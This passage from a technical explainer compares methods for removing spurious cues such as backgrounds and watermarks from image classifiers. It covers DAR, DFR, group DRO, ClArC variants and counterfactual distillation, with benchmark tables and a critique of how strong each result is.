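| Dataset | Cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | Digit | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Spuco-Animals | Background | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| Spawrious (dog breeds) | Background | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
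| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | Background and second object | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

DAR beat DFR on every dataset, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. It also beat DFR when Chew and Wang used a larger ResNet, started from a pretrained network or weakened the link between cue and label. On Dominoes, DAR scored higher than group DRO, but the two were effectively tied because group DRO's accuracy varied by about two points between runs.

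On Waterbirds, group DRO beat DAR by 2.1 points. Two simpler methods also did slightly better than DAR. Giving the rare groups more weight reached 75.0%, and discarding images until all groups were the same size reached 75.1%. These methods train the whole network, so they may have produced better features for birds, while DAR was limited to the network's existing features. In another test, Chew and Wang trained the original network with a method designed to produce better features, and both DFR and DAR improved, which supports the idea that feature quality limits these methods.

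### What this means for watermarks

None of the six datasets contains watermarks. The Dominoes digit is the closest equivalent, but it sits beside the photograph and takes up as many cells as the photograph in every image. A source tag at the edge of a horse photograph would be similar, because most of the horse lies in other cells.

A transparent mark across the object is harder to separate. Chew and Wang tested the extreme case with coloured handwritten digits, where the colour predicts the label and covers exactly the same pixels as the shape. Attention did only about as well as DFR, because no cell contained the shape without the colour. A stock-photo watermark repeated over the whole image would cause the same problem. The text on ImageNet's cartons covers only about one row of seven, so attention could give that row little weight and still use the cardboard above and below, although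 neighbouring cells may also respond to the text. Hair colour partly overlaps with the signs of gender in a face, and the gain there suggests that some separation is enough to help. However, that gain was only 1.2 points, and DFR's own results varied by about as much between runs.

Both methods also need balanced images, so someone must already know what the cue is. Balancing the images is easier for a watermark than for a background, because a developer can paste the mark onto images of every class. Watermark augmentation did this for the carton text and retrained only the last layer, but some reliance on the text remained. If some channels respond to both text and cardboard, that would help explain why.

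The experiments show that GAP limits what a new head can repair, but not that GAP made the network learn the digit. The convolutional layers had learned both halves before any repair began, and Chew and Wang did not compare networks trained with different pooling from the start. The claim about repair would also be stronger with a control that retrains a flattened head on the same balanced images. That head could give the top half of the grid a weight of zero, so its result would show whether Dominoes requires attention or only a head that can tell positions apart.

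### Removing a direction inside the network

A developer can also correct for a watermark before the evidence reaches the pooling layer. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) reported their discovery of the carton text and proposed a repair, *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC). ClArC treats the watermark as a direction in the space of a layer's responses.

To find the direction, the developer collects images of one class with and without the mark and records the layer's responses to each. The developer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses. Its weights, scaled to length one, form a vector $v$ called a *concept activation vector*. The images all come from one class because if the marked images were all cartons and the unmarked ones were not, the direction would also reflect features of cardboard.

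The *augmentative* version, A-ClArC, adds the mark to images of all classes, either as pixels or as a shift along $v$, and continues training. It is a relative of watermark augmentation that also works for cues nobody can easily paste into a photograph. The *projective* version, P-ClArC, needs no further training. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces the responses $a$ with

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z) ,$$

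where $z$ is the average response to unmarked images. The product $v^{\top}(a - z)$ measures how far an image lies from the average unmarked one along the watermark's direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that distance.

P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network uses is at right angles to $v$. In the second two-channel example, the digit moves the pooled features by (2, 1) and the aeroplane moves them by (2, 2), which is nearly the same direction. Removing the digit's direction reduces the aeroplane's effect to (−0.4, 0.8), about a third of its original length. In the first example, where the directions are identical, nothing would remain of the aeroplane's effect.

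Applied to pooled features, P-ClArC only changes the head. The class weights $w$ become $w - (w^{\top}v)\,v$ and the constant changes to match, so a retrained head could do anything the projection does. At an earlier layer, the direction can include where on the grid a response occurs. Delzer and Bender usually got their best results with directions that kept the positions separate instead of averaging each map first, but the advantage was mostly too small to matter.

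### What the compensation achieved

Anders and colleagues tested A-ClArC on VGG-16, which has no global average pooling, with 100 ImageNet classes. They pasted each artefact into training images of all classes, trained the network for ten more rounds and tested it with the artefact added to every validation image. As a control, they gave a second copy the same extra training without the added artefacts.

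The network with A-ClArC was clearly more accurate than the control on images with the Chinese carton text. The gain was also large for a puzzle-piece pattern found on many "jigsaw puzzle" photographs. With the pattern on every image, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the treated network reached about 50%. Accuracy on unaltered images did not visibly fall. The treatment made little difference for a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks and a small one from the trading site Alibaba, but these marks had barely affected the network before treatment.

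The evidence for P-ClArC is less direct. In one test, Anders and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions, where coloured plasters appear only beside harmless moles. A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a mole could miss a cancer. At one layer, shifting all images along the plaster direction lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the projection restored it to 0.96.

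This test used the same vector to cause the damage and to undo it, so a good result was likely even if the vector didn't represent plasters. At the input layer, for example, the vector did not behave like a sign of a mole at all, yet the projection still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. Anders and colleagues recognised that they needed separate evidence that the vector represented plasters, and looked for it in relevance maps, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

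They also do not expect P-ClArC to improve performance on new images, because it suppresses a cue without teaching the network anything about the object. In a test on faces, they tried to stop the network from using shirt collars as a sign of "male". The vector for collars also picked up visible ears, and the network's overall accuracy fell.

### Later versions and a test with a watermark

*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) addresses the harm to clean images by applying the projection only when a condition indicates that the artefact is present. This did better than P-ClArC in various scenarios, but the condition can fail to recognise an artefact. Another version from 2024, *Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC), retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along $v$:

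$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a projection, the penalty can apply to only some classes, which is useful when text is a spurious cue for cartons but a core feature of book jackets.

A 2025 refinement changes how the developer finds $v$. Delzer and Bender give its formula as the covariance between the responses and the presence of the mark, divided by the variance of that presence. For a mark that is either present or absent, this equals the average response with the mark minus the average response without it. A linear classifier's weights can point in a different direction, because training also adjusts them to cancel noise in other channels. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the difference in averages usually worked better than the classifier's weights.

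*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD). An image generator alters a training photograph just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the object has changed. For example, if the face still isn't smiling and only the watermark has become bolder, the altered photograph goes into the training set with its old label, "not smiling". CFKD thus creates the rare combinations of object and cue that DFR and group DRO need to find in existing data, and nobody has to label the cue in advance.

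Delzer and Bender's comparison includes an actual watermark but not DAR. They added a copyright tag to the lower right corner of celebrity portraits and trained a ResNet-18, which uses GAP, to recognise smiles. In the first version of the data, 98% of smiling faces had a bold tag and 98% of the others had a faint one. In the second, 98% of smiling faces had a faint tag, while the others were split evenly between the two tags. The training set had only 800 images, with eight in each rare group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

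| Repair | Bold tag on most smiling faces | Bold tag on few smiling faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| DFR | 34.1 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.8 | 42.7 |
| P-ClArC | 27.6 | 14.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 32.6 | 65.4 |
| CFKD | 51.2 | 84.4 |

Guessing would score 50% in every group, so most of these repairs left the network worse than chance on faces with an unusual tag.

The comparison puts DFR at a disadvantage because it had only 32 balanced images, all from the data the network had already trained on. In the second version, the network classified every training image correctly before the repair, so the errors that drive the gradient were close to zero and gave little signal for changing the head. In the first version, the network still misclassified most training images in its worst group, and DFR helped considerably more. Chew and Wang avoid this problem by using 1,000 separate images.

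CFKD's lead also calls for some caution. Bender helped develop the method, and the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer would not have in practice. In one version of the tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. It also takes a lot of resources, and needs more as the number of classes grows, because each change from one class to another requires its own altered images.

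The other methods need labels for the tag, which Delzer and Bender tried to obtain by grouping heatmaps with SpRAy. Only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy in the first version fell from 32.6% to 12.6%, but group DRO's rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Group DRO's improvement with worse labels suggests that chance played a large part. Delzer and Bender chose each method's settings using only two validation images per rare group, so small differences in the table mean little.

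*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) repairs the data instead of the network. It trains five copies of a small convolutional network on contaminated images, uses explanations of their predictions to clean the images and then trains a new network from scratch. On test images that still contained the artefact, spread evenly over all classes, the method did better than the alternatives for all three kinds of artefact tested. This approach avoids the problem of channels that already mix object and cue, but it requires training again, which may be acceptable for a small network and prohibitive for a large one.
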